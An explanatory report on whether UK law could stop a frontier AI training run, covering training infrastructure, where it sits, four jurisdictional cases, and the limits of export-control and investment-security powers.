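# Could the UK legally stop a frontier AI training run? The statutory powers and their limits

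## What a halt order must do, and which training Britain can reach

A halt order is an enforceable legal order to stop an AI training run that is under way or about to begin. No Act of Parliament expressly provides for one, so a British minister would have to find the authority in a law passed for another purpose, such as controlling exports, vetting takeovers, managing emergencies or protecting computer networks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to use "every power at our disposal" for the safety of the public. Whether existing powers could stop a training run depends largely on what a run physically is and where it happens.

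### What a training run is and what it needs

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. The chips process data in many batches. After each one, they measure how far the model's output is from the target and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Later stages usually reward the model for good answers or completed tasks instead of giving it text to imitate. The finished weights and the code that runs them make up the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

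Chips fail often at this scale, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the model's current weights and the other data needed to resume training. A developer can also use a checkpoint to move a run to another country. A 10-terabyte checkpoint (an invented but plausible size) would take a little over two hours to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a suitable cluster abroad could then continue the run.

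The chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or custom designs such as the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google makes for itself. They sit in a data centre, connected by fast links, and need heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. The largest run to date drew over 100 megawatts on average, according to Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw*, which relies on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site, roughly ten times as large, uses about as much power as a million American homes.

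A run also needs data, and staff to monitor the run, diagnose faults and restart it. Neither has to be near the chips, because an engineer in London can manage a run in Iowa and data can be sent over a network. The chips, the building and the power supply stay in one place, which makes them the natural target for an order.

A legal power that takes a month to use can stop only training runs that are large by the standards of the day, and a developer with enough chips can shorten even those. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the training time of GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, at 90 to 100 days. Frontier runs have since grown longer by about 40% a year, and Epoch AI expects them to level off at around nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. However, the same amount of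 computation takes less and less time. Lee calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or about one every 31 hours. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises clusters of up to a million chips that cut training from months to weeks.

### Why stopping training differs from blocking a release

Product law normally applies when somebody supplies a product, but a model still in training has not been supplied to a customer, advertised or imported. A law that forbids offering a dangerous model to the public therefore leaves the developer free to finish training it.

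A power to halt AI can easily be drafted in a way that misses training. In June 2026 MPs had before them a new clause on "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, which the press calls a "kill switch". The text, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), covers AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, and defines that phrase as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the providers of essential services. A half-trained model is available to neither group, so it falls outside the definition. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists weak controls on training and the lack of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps in British law.

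The case for acting during training is that finished weights are very hard to contain. The developer can use the model inside the company without releasing it, a thief can copy it, and nobody can recall the weights once the developer publishes them. But a minister who acts during training has thin evidence, and would have much better evidence after the run ends. Tests on a partly trained model may be a poor guide to what the final one will do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, is not a regulator and sees partly trained models by voluntary agreement.

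A halt order must stop the computation and prevent anyone from resuming it elsewhere, which means controlling copies of the weights. An order that only shuts down a data centre leaves the developer with a checkpoint and a strong reason to move it abroad. The order could require the developer to freeze the weights or delete them. Freezing is easier to defend in court, because the developer can resume training if the order turns out to be wrong.

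### How much frontier training happens in Britain

Britain can probably reach very little frontier AI training, and possibly none. The committee observes that firms based in the US and China develop most of the most advanced models, and says they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computation behind the frontier models in Epoch's database. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the US had about 75% of total computing power and China 15%.

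Google DeepMind complicates the question of which training Britain can reach. It has its headquarters in London and develops Gemini, one of the leading model families, but it belongs to an American company. Marin (2025) reported in *Google challenges Nvidia* that Google had confirmed training Gemini 3 Pro entirely on its own TPU chips. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of large AI sites lists 17 under Google DeepMind's name, all in the United States, including Papillion in Nebraska and The Dalles in Oregon. The table also includes sites in Portugal, Malaysia, Indonesia, China and the United Arab Emirates, but none in Britain.

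That isn't proof, because *AI data centers* by Epoch AI covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing by September 2026, and a British site could be in the other 56%. Google also discloses little about where it trains its models. The head of its cloud business told DCD, a trade publication, that the first Gemini Ultra was trained across several sites, but would not say how many. Still, a frontier-scale cluster is hard to hide in a country with so few large data centres, and most likely people in London are directing work on chips in the United States.

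The British sites are small by comparison. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, compiled a dataset of 154 operating data centres with a total capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts. Of these, 93 are under 10 megawatts, and only one, the Vantage campus near Cardiff, is over 100. Most of that capacity is not used for training frontier models. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment according to Epoch AI, more than half the capacity Alexander found across the UK.

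New British projects keep running into the same shortage of affordable power. The company Nscale is building a site at Loughton in Essex with 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and up to 90 megawatts of power. It is claimed to be the UK's largest AI data centre, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Pratty (2026) reported in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* that the site's grid connection will not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. OpenAI had planned a British branch of its Stargate programme and spoke of taking up to 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later. It paused the project in April 2026 and said that conditions on regulation and energy costs had to improve, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI still meant to expand its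 London office.

Britain also has public machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's fastest supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists large-scale model training among its purposes. Companies get about a quarter of its time, and one of them, the start-up Cosine, is training a language model on it (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). Olson reports that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single American site, about forty times as many as Isambard-AI has. Cambridge has a smaller machine called Dawn, and the government has announced £750 million for a new one in Edinburgh, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. The government would not need a halt order for any of these public machines, at least at first, because a public committee already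 decides who gets time on Isambard.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the UK has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. That is about right for now at the frontier, leaving out the American-owned Google DeepMind. The company most likely to change this is Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that the former DeepMind researcher David Silver launched in 2026 with the stated aim of building superintelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that investors valued it at $5 billion in April. The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, so it may depend less than its rivals on text collected from the internet. That could make data law less useful for stopping its training runs. The company will use Nvidia chips from Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's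 David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google rents out chips in many countries, and a British minister's power over the ones Ineffable uses would depend on where they are.

This could change by 2030. Alexander counts 5,335 megawatts of projects from established operators, 73% of it in sites above 100 megawatts, and American firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the list. If those sites open, Britain will have data centres that can host a frontier run, mostly under foreign control. Officials may not know what goes on inside them, and a minister can't halt a run that the government doesn't know about. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, wrote in evidence to a parliamentary committee that the scale of demand from AI training there "remains unclear".

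### Four test cases

A power that works against one kind of training run may be useless against another, depending mostly on where the chips and the people are. The possible runs fall into four cases.

| Case | Who trains the model | Where the chips are | Who in the UK could obey an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A UK company | UK | The developer, its staff, and whoever operates the chips |
| B | A foreign lab, renting chips remotely | UK | The firm that operates or rents out the chips |
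| C | Staff in London | Abroad | The staff and the company that employs them |
| D | A foreign lab | Abroad | Nobody directly involved in the run |

Cases A and B are domestic training, meaning training on chips located in the UK, whoever owns or rents them. OpenAI's paused project would have made case B possible. Google DeepMind is the obvious example of case C. A halt order would be less effective there because the parent company can transfer control of the run to colleagues in California without interrupting the training. Case D describes most of the world's frontier training.

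The numbers in Case A are invented. A UK company has a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and is on day 20 of a planned 90-day run. The site would be among the largest in the country but has less than a tenth of the power of Colossus 2. It would hold the equivalent of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2022, if its ratio of chips to power matched that of the biggest American sites in Epoch's data. Case A assumes 100,000. Isambard-AI would need about four and a half years to do the same run.

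By day 20 the company has finished 22% of the planned computation and has 70 days to go. The run has already used about four times the computation that went into GPT-4, so the checkpoint from day 20 is valuable in its own right. By the end, the run will have used nearly nineteen times as much as GPT-4. These multiples are scaled from the Atlanta site, which Epoch's table lists at about 370,000 H100 equivalents in late 2025, when Lee estimated that it could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. At similar efficiency, the 100,000 H100 equivalents in case A could do about six a month. Any procedure that takes longer than the remaining ten weeks will produce an order only after the model is finished.

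A single training run can fall under more than one of these cases. In 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over low-bandwidth networks, using two generations of chips. That model is small, and nobody has shown that a frontier run can be spread across distant countries as efficiently. But if a developer kept a third of its chips in Britain and the rest in Norway, an order that bound only the British chips would slow the run without ending it.

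### What the law requires of any order

Ministers need a legal power to stop a lawful business, even if they think it dangerous. In the Case of Proclamations in 1610, the judges held that the King could not create a new offence by announcing it. In Entick v Carrington in 1765, they held that a minister's warrant was no defence to trespass unless a law authorised it. The Crown still has some powers that do not come from an Act, known as the royal prerogative, but the courts will not allow ministers to invent new ones. In practice, a halt order has to come from an Act or from regulations, which are law that ministers make under an Act.

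Even when an Act gives ministers a power, they must use it for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. The leading case, Padfield v Minister of Agriculture (1968), concerned a complaint about milk prices. The minister appeared to have complete discretion over whether to refer it to a committee, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that he had to exercise that discretion in line with the policy of the Act. In Ahmed v HM Treasury (2010), the Supreme Court quashed an order freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, even though the parent Act let ministers make any provision that seemed "necessary or expedient". The court held that such general words could not authorise so serious an interference with basic rights. The company in case A could cite that judgment to challenge a halt order made under a broadly worded power.

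An order must also be proportionate where it interferes with rights under the Human Rights Act 1998, including a company's right to its possessions. Some Acts include a similar test in the power itself. The usual test comes from Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013). A court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting the right, whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to those affected. In that case, the Treasury had shut one Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets to hinder nuclear proliferation. It lost, partly because it could not justify singling out that bank when others posed the same risk. It also lost on fairness because it had not let the bank respond beforehand.

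The company in case A could use both points. It could ask why the government should stop this run when American labs are doing larger ones that Britain cannot stop, and why AISI should not test the day-20 checkpoint first. Neither argument is sure to win. A government with specific evidence about this model would have a decent answer to the first, and real urgency can excuse a lack of notice. But a minister who can point only to a general worry about frontier AI would have a weak case.

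The company would make these arguments through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision. In England and Wales the claimant must apply to the High Court promptly, and normally within three months. In urgent cases a judge can hear a request to suspend an order within days, sometimes hours. The order binds the company until a judge suspends or quashes it. Judges largely defer to ministers on how serious a threat to national security is, but much less on what the words of an Act mean. A halt order is therefore more likely to fail because the power doesn't cover training than because a judge thinks the danger is exaggerated.

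Cases C and D also raise a question of territory. Parliament can make law about conduct abroad, but the courts presume that an Act applies only within the UK unless its wording shows otherwise. Even if an Act did apply abroad, a fine would be hard to enforce against a lab with no staff, customers or property in Britain, though few of the big American labs lack all three.

### Five questions for any power

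Five questions bring out whether a given power could serve as a halt order.

1. What triggers it? The minister may need an emergency, a change of ownership or a threat to a network before the power exists at all.
2. Whom does it bind: the developer, the operator of the chips, the employees, the electricity supplier?
3. What can it forbid? A ban on exporting weights is no use against a run that stays at home.
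4. How long does it last? In case A it has to start within days, and then hold for as long as the danger does.
5. How is it enforced? A large fine after the event may look cheap to a company with a $5 billion valuation, and officials might need to cut the power themselves.

The last-resort clause from June 2026 can serve as a test case. It would let regulations give the Secretary of State power to direct a shutdown. The Secretary of State would have to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an AI system already in use has caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. The power is aimed at data centres and could shut down a whole building. Operators of sites used for training would have to install the equipment needed to comply. The clause sets no time limit, but the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days,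 and the operator would have to go through a review before restarting. Operators who neglected their preparations would commit an offence, and officials could then close the premises or turn systems off, subject to an application to the High Court, which could award compensation.

That power is strong on four of the questions. In case A, however, its trigger would not be met, because the model on day 20 is not in use and has not compromised anything. The site would have an off switch, but the minister would have no legal ground to use it.

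## Export Control Act 2002: control over what leaves the country

The Export Control Act 2002 lets the Secretary of State ban or license the movement of goods, technology and technical help out of the United Kingdom. A minister can use it within a day, for almost any security reason, and breaking a ban can carry up to ten years in prison. But the Act only controls movement, so it can't stop a training run that stays on chips in Britain. It is more useful against people in Britain who train a model abroad.

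Under the Act, ministers make control orders, which are regulations that ban an activity or require a licence for it. The main one in force is the Export Control Order 2008.

### Four kinds of control

| Control | What ministers can ban or license | The link with another country |
|---|---|---|
| Export (section 1) | Taking goods out of the UK | The goods must leave |
| Transfer (section 2) | Passing on technology by any means, including speech | The technology must leave the UK, or a UK person must send it from one foreign place to another, or there must be reason to believe that somebody may use it abroad |
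| Technical assistance (section 3) | Services connected with developing, producing or using goods or technology | The assistance must take place outside the UK |
| Trade (section 4) | Buying, selling, hiring or moving goods, and arranging such deals | The control must correspond to, or connect with, an export or transfer control |

A "UK person" is a British national or a body incorporated in the UK.

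In a training run, the chips are goods, and the code, weights and engineers' know-how are technology. The Act defines technology as information that someone could use to develop, produce or use any goods or software, or to carry on "an activity of any other kind whatsoever". Weights clearly meet this definition. None of the four controls covers the computation itself, because a company that adjusts weights on its own chips in Essex has not sent, sold or taught anything to anyone.

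The Act's trade controls would be hard to use against a training run in Britain. Section 4 doesn't mention a border, and the Act counts hiring goods as acquiring them, so ministers might try to forbid developers to hire AI chips in Britain without a licence. But a purely British rental has little connection with any export or transfer control. Hiring also normally means taking possession of the goods, whereas a cloud customer only sends instructions to somebody else's machine. If a company already has its chips, there is no deal left to forbid. The 2008 Order applies the trade control power only to deals, mostly in weapons, that move goods between two foreign countries.

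### The rules that come closest to home

Section 2 also allows controls on transfers within the UK if there is reason to believe the technology may be used abroad. The obvious target is a foreign visitor who collects missile designs in the UK and takes them home.

In case A, where a UK company is on day 20 of a 90-day run, the condition about foreign use is easy to meet, since anyone who builds a frontier model will want foreign customers. It is harder to find a transfer to prohibit. A control order could stop the company from handing its code to a separate firm that operates the chips, or from copying checkpoints between two data centres. If the company had split the run across two British sites, the order could stop the joint run, because the chips at each site would have to exchange updates constantly. On a literal reading, even an engineer in London who sends a code fix to a data centre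 in Essex makes a transfer.

That is about the best argument a government lawyer could make under this Act, but it isn't very good. By day 20 the code, data and weights are probably all in one building, so the company could move its engineers there and carry on. A court might also refuse to treat a company's messages to its own computer as a transfer. Under the Padfield rule, ministers must use a power for the purpose of the Act, which here is to control what reaches other countries.

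The 2008 Order uses the power over domestic transfers only where weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are involved. Article 10 prohibits a person from passing software or technology to anyone else in the UK if two conditions are met. First, the sender must be aware that it is intended for WMD purposes, or the Secretary of State must have told them that it is or may be. Second, the sender must know, or have been told by the Secretary of State, that it may be used abroad. Article 19 applies a similar rule to technical assistance for people or places abroad. These end-use rules also cover technology that is on no control list, as the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* explains to its researchers.

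Article 10 of the Order lets the Secretary of State ban a transfer quickly, by informing the company rather than making new regulations. But the ban depends on what the technology is "intended" for, and a frontier model's potential to help somebody build a biological weapon doesn't show that anybody intends to use it that way. The Order lowers the bar by covering technology that "may be" intended for WMD purposes "in part". Its definition of WMD purposes includes detecting and identifying such weapons, so a developer with a biological defence contract could fall within it. Even so, a valid notice would ban only the transfer, and the company could go on training.

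### What ministers must show, and how fast they can act

The Act limits the purposes of a control order only loosely. Ministers can use one to carry out an international obligation, to control military equipment and technology, or to control anything whose transfer or use is "capable of having" one of several harmful consequences. These include damage to the national security of the UK or a friendly state, instability abroad, the spread of WMD, breaches of human rights, terrorism and serious crime. The Secretary of State decides whether the item meets this test when making the order. For a frontier model, a minister could cite the risk of hacking or biological weapons, and a judge would be reluctant to disagree.

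Even these limits do not apply if the control order expires within 12 months. Ministers can then act for a purpose that isn't on the list, and the order can take effect before Parliament votes. It lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. If a minister made an order on day 20 of case A, just before a six-week summer recess, it could last about 80 days without a vote, which is longer than the 70 days left in the run. But the exception removes only the limits on purpose, so a short-lived order must still control an export, a transfer, assistance abroad or a connected trade.

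A longer-lasting control order normally goes through the negative procedure, which means it becomes law on the date the minister chooses unless either House votes to annul it. Ministers need advance approval from both Houses only to change the categories in the Act's Schedule.

Under section 8, a control order can't restrict the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, the publication of information, or the sharing of information that is already public, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. The Secretary of State makes that judgement, and a court can review it. A developer could argue that its engineers' messages are research, or that it plans to publish the weights. Ministers would have a decent argument that restricting publication is necessary, because published weights can't be withdrawn. After publication, however,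 a ban on sharing the weights would be hard to justify as necessary because it would achieve almost nothing.

The 2008 Order exempts technology in the public domain from many of its controls, including article 10. It also exempts basic scientific research from the controls on military items and some dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses), but not from the WMD rules. Basic scientific research means work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not for a practical aim, so a university experiment might qualify, but a commercial training run would not.

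The penalties depend mainly on what the offender knew. Someone who transfers listed technology without a licence, but without intending to evade the law, faces only a fine. The government raised the maximum from £1,000 to £2,500 in May 2025, according to *NTE 2025/13* (2025), a notice from the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles export licences. Breaking the WMD rules can bring two years in prison, and knowingly evading a ban can bring ten. Customs law sets the penalties for exporting physical goods. A new control order could create its own offences, with prison terms of up to ten years. For a company with billions at stake, the prison terms matter far more than the fines, because its staff would serve them.

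### Advanced chips are on the list, but weights are not

Most export licensing works through a list of items. The December 2025 edition of the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes the chips used for frontier training. The entry covers any integrated circuit with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more:

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

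The calculation counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. A separate entry covers computers that contain such chips.

The UK first listed advanced chips in April 2024. The original entry, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, set a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. When the government planned to change the technical details in 2025, the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) described the target as chips "most suitable for AI training". In December 2025 the unit moved the entry to the main dual-use list, as it announced in *NTE 2025/30* (2025).

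The owner of a listed chip needs a licence to send it abroad, but these controls do not restrict using it for training in Britain. If anything, the listing keeps computing power in the country.

Model weights almost certainly need no licence at present. The list's computer category has no entry for them, and the entries added in December 2025 did not include one. A particular model could still fall under an entry because of what it does. For example, the list covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software (tools for breaking into computers). But it would be hard to describe a general-purpose model that way just because it is good at hacking.

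Ministers could quickly add model weights to the export control list. To change the list, the Secretary of State signs regulations and lays them before Parliament. The minister signed the *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 28 April, laid them the next day and brought them into force on 20 May. The December changes took about four weeks. UK Parliament's record of the *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows that the parliamentary procedure ended on 12 January 2026, almost a month after the new entries became law. Britain would not have to wait for an international agreement either, because the chip entry began as a purely national control.

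The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. A British entry could use a similar definition, but it would still cover only the movement of weights.

### What the US did over Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to two finished AI models. Anthropic, an American developer, had launched Claude Fable 5 as its most powerful public model. Three days later, on 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping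 US Order*, 2026).

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the US order to block foreign access did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, because that was the sure way to comply. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that both models ran on a shared cloud service and that the company chose not to try to sort its users by nationality. It adds that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

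The order restricted who could use the two models, which were already finished, and did not stop training. Anthropic still had the weights and its chips, and its American staff could still train the next model. The order came closest to affecting training through the workforce, because Anthropic said it also covered the company's foreign employees. Such a restriction could considerably delay a lab that relies on foreign researchers.

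British ministers could do only part of this. US export law has long treated the release of technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. The British Act has no such rule. Its controls on transfers within the UK depend on where the technology may be used, not on the recipient's nationality, so ministers could not use the Act to bar a French engineer in London from accessing a model simply for being French.

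Ministers also lack a general power to restrict unlisted items by letter. The 2008 Order lets the Secretary of State do this, by informing the sender, only in special cases, such as when an item is for WMD purposes or for use by the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo. Ministers gained a related power on 13 May 2026, under sanctions regulations described in Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026). It lets them require a licence for particular exports, as Brohi explains in *Goods exporters face stringent requirements under new compliance measures*. But this is a sanctions power, and ministers would have no reason to use it on a British training run with no link to a sanctioned country.

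A new 12-month control order would probably work against a model that runs on British servers, because the Act's definition of technology is broad enough to cover the information in a model's answers. Ministers could therefore forbid the operator to serve anyone abroad, and the operator might respond by switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. Ministers couldn't do the same to Fable 5 where it runs on American servers, because answers sent from there to British users enter the UK rather than leave it. The order would stop people from using a finished model, but it wouldn't stop the training of the next one.

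### Import controls under the 1939 Act

Britain gets its AI chips from abroad, so ministers could try to stop them at the border. The 2002 Act replaced the export powers in the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act 1939 but left its import powers in force, so ministers can still use the older Act to ban or license imports of goods.

An import ban could prevent a run whose chips have not arrived. For instance, a ban made before delivery would leave Nscale with an empty building at Loughton. The ban would come too late in case A, because the company already has its chips. Some will fail, and the company could not import replacements, but it probably keeps spares and needs only ten more weeks. A ban on a whole class of chips would also affect universities, hospitals and every other buyer unless ministers licensed imports one by one. The power could seriously limit how much frontier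 training Britain can host in future, but ministers could not use it to order a run to stop.

### The four cases

In **Case A** (a UK company on UK chips), the Act can't stop the run, but a 12-month control order could ban any transfer of the weights abroad from day 20. This would usefully support a halt order made under another law by making it a crime to move the checkpoint and resume training elsewhere. Ministers would have to act without warning, since the copying might take only a couple of hours. Officials would also struggle to detect it.

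Ministers might have more success bargaining over an export licence, which under the 2008 Order can include conditions that require "any act or omission" before or after the export. If the company needed a licence to send its model abroad, the Secretary of State could grant one on condition that it paused training and let AISI test the checkpoint. The company could challenge a condition that had little to do with the export. It could also finish the model without a licence, for British customers or its own use, though few investors would be happy with that.

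In Case B, where a foreign lab rents UK chips, the Act might stop a run in practice. The chips stay in Britain, so the rental is not an export of goods. But the lab's engineers need measurements and error reports throughout the run, and the lab needs the weights at the end. All of this is technology leaving the UK. A control order could forbid the British operator to send any of it, leaving the engineers abroad unable to see what their run was doing. If the lab was working for the armed forces of a country under an arms embargo, ministers could block the transfer of the weights under the existing Order by notifying the operator.

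The lab could respond by flying engineers to Britain and keeping the weights here until the order expired. To prevent that, ministers might try to license the rental as technical assistance, since computing power is a service that helps to develop technology. They would have to pair this with a transfer control, on weights for example. They would also have to persuade a court that work done on chips in Britain counts as assistance "outside the United Kingdom" because the customer is abroad, which is arguable at best. A control order would be a more dependable way to gather information. It can require people to keep records and report to officials, so the government could find out which foreign customers were using British chips and for what.

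**Case C: staff in London, chips abroad.** The Act works best in this case. Every instruction an engineer in London sends to a cluster in Iowa leaves the country, and the engineer's work is also technical assistance to a place abroad. A control order could forbid both on the day it was made. Some of the know-how may already need a licence, because the control list covers technology for using computers that contain advanced chips. The government made such licences easier to get in June 2026, when it issued a general licence for dual-use exports to low-risk destinations including the US, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items* (2026). But the Secretary of State can suspend a general licence for a single user by serving a notice, and the suspension stands during any appeal.

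If the developer is a British company that rents chips abroad, as Ineffable Intelligence may do, such an order would be close to a halt order. The company could not get round it by moving staff to the cluster, because ministers can apply these controls to UK persons anywhere in the world. The order would not switch the chips off, but a large run that nobody could tend would probably not last long. (Ministers would have to remember to exempt the instruction to stop.)

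A Google DeepMind run would be harder to stop, because colleagues in California could take over. An order could forbid the London staff to help with the handover, which might delay the run by days or weeks, depending on how much the California staff already knew.

**Case D: a foreign lab on foreign chips.** The Act can't stop this run, because nothing the run needs is leaving Britain. Ministers could forbid British citizens at an American lab to work on it, since controls on technical assistance can apply to UK persons abroad, as they already do for WMD under the 2008 Order. But the ban would be very hard to enforce in California, and the lab could give the work to somebody else.

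## National Security and Investment Act 2021: control over who acquires AI companies and assets

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a deal that gives somebody control of a company or an asset, and then block it, unwind it or attach conditions. An order under the Act can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", which is wide enough to cover a training run, and it can take effect on the day a minister makes it. The Export Control Act gives ministers no power that far-reaching. But ministers first need a trigger event, in which somebody has gained control of something or is about to, and the danger has to come from that event. A developer that trains with its own money, on chips it has owned for years, creates no trigger event for ministers to examine.

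The Act gives these powers to the Secretary of State. In July 2026 the government announced that the Investment Security Unit, whose officials do the work, would move from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's summary of the latest annual report on the Act.

### What counts as gaining control

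A person gains control of a company by acquiring a right or interest that has one of these effects:

- their shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%;
- their votes let them pass or block any class of resolution governing the company;
- they can materially influence the company's policy, whatever the size of their stake, and could not do so before.

The Act covers a foreign company that carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people in the UK, so it covers most of the big American labs.

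The rules on assets matter more for a training run. A "qualifying asset" is land, moveable property, or "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. Chips are moveable property. The Act's examples of ideas, information or techniques include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights aren't listed but plainly belong in this category, as does an engineer's know-how. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how somebody else uses it. A licence or lease, as well as a purchase, could therefore be a trigger event.

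Assets abroad also count if they are used in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying people in the UK. Information must meet the same condition, wherever it is.

The Act sets no minimum price and applies to British and foreign buyers alike. A British company that buys chips from a British dealer gains control of a qualifying asset, so a minister could in principle call in the purchase. According to Goodwin, investors linked to the UK featured in 52% of call-ins and in five of the nine final orders in the year to March 2026.

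### From notification to final order

Buyers must notify the government in advance only if they are acquiring shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas. If they complete such a deal without approval, it is legally void. Anyone else can notify voluntarily, and many do for certainty. The mandatory rules do not currently cover purchases of assets or stakes that give only material influence. Ministers can call in any kind of deal without waiting for a notification.

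| Stage | Time allowed | What the Secretary of State needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a notification | No fixed limit; 11 working days on average in 2025–26 | A complete form |
| Review of the notification | 30 working days | Nothing further |
| Call-in | For a completed deal, normally six months from learning of it and five years from the event | Reasonable suspicion of a trigger event that may create a national security risk |
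| Initial assessment | 30 working days | Nothing further |
| Extension | 45 working days | Reasonable belief that there is a trigger event and a resulting risk, and a need for more time |
| Further extension | As long as the acquirer agrees to in writing | The same two facts on the balance of probabilities, and a need for time to decide on an order |
| Final order | Before the assessment ends | The same two facts on the balance of probabilities, and an order that is necessary and proportionate |

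At last year's average acceptance time, a notified deal could take 116 working days (about 23 weeks) to pass through all these stages, even without a voluntary extension. The assessment period also pauses while ministers wait for information they have formally demanded. In Case A, the UK company is on day 20 of a 90-day run, so only 50 working days remain. But the time limits are maximums, and ministers who already know what they want to stop could act much faster.

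Ministers can call in each trigger event only once. If they examine a deal and clear it, they can't reopen it just because the company later starts a worrying training run, unless somebody gave them false or misleading information. A cautious developer could therefore protect a big chip purchase by notifying it voluntarily and waiting for clearance.

### Interim and final orders

The fastest tool in the Act is the interim order. The Secretary of State can make one at any time during the assessment, including on its first day, to prevent "pre-emptive action", which means anything that might prejudice the government's ability to deal with the case. The obvious use is to stop a buyer from merging two companies or transferring secrets before officials reach a decision.

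Training could fit this definition, because a company that finished a run while ministers were considering whether to restrict it would defeat the purpose of the assessment. Copying a checkpoint abroad would do the same. An interim order made on day 20 could therefore pause the run and freeze the weights for the whole assessment. The two fixed periods add up to 75 working days, or about 15 weeks. In case A that is longer than the rest of the run, although a paused run would still be unfinished when the assessment ended.

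A final order can last indefinitely, though ministers must keep it under review. It can bind any person, not only the buyer, so it could cover a data centre operator. It can also appoint somebody "to conduct or supervise the conduct of activities". A minister could use this power to place an AISI engineer on site with authority to see the logs and stop the training run. Before making a final order, the Secretary of State must consider any representations from the company. This duty does not apply to interim orders, but the general law on fairness does.

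Both kinds of order can apply to conduct abroad by British nationals, UK residents, UK companies and anyone who carries on business in the UK. An order could therefore also forbid the company in case A from restarting from its checkpoint in Norway.

Breaking either kind of order without reasonable excuse is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers can instead impose a civil penalty on a business of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can add a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover. A start-up with little revenue that defied an order for the remaining 70 days of case A would face at most about £24 million in civil penalties, which investors in a multi-billion-pound company might accept. Ministers can also ask a court for an injunction, which would be harder to ignore because defying it is contempt of court, for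 which directors can go to prison.

The government has enforced the Act lightly. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, notes that officials identified 42 potential offences of completing a deal without approval in 2025–26 and imposed no penalties. Most were presumably cases of missing paperwork, so they are weak evidence of how ministers would treat a lab that ignored an order to stop.

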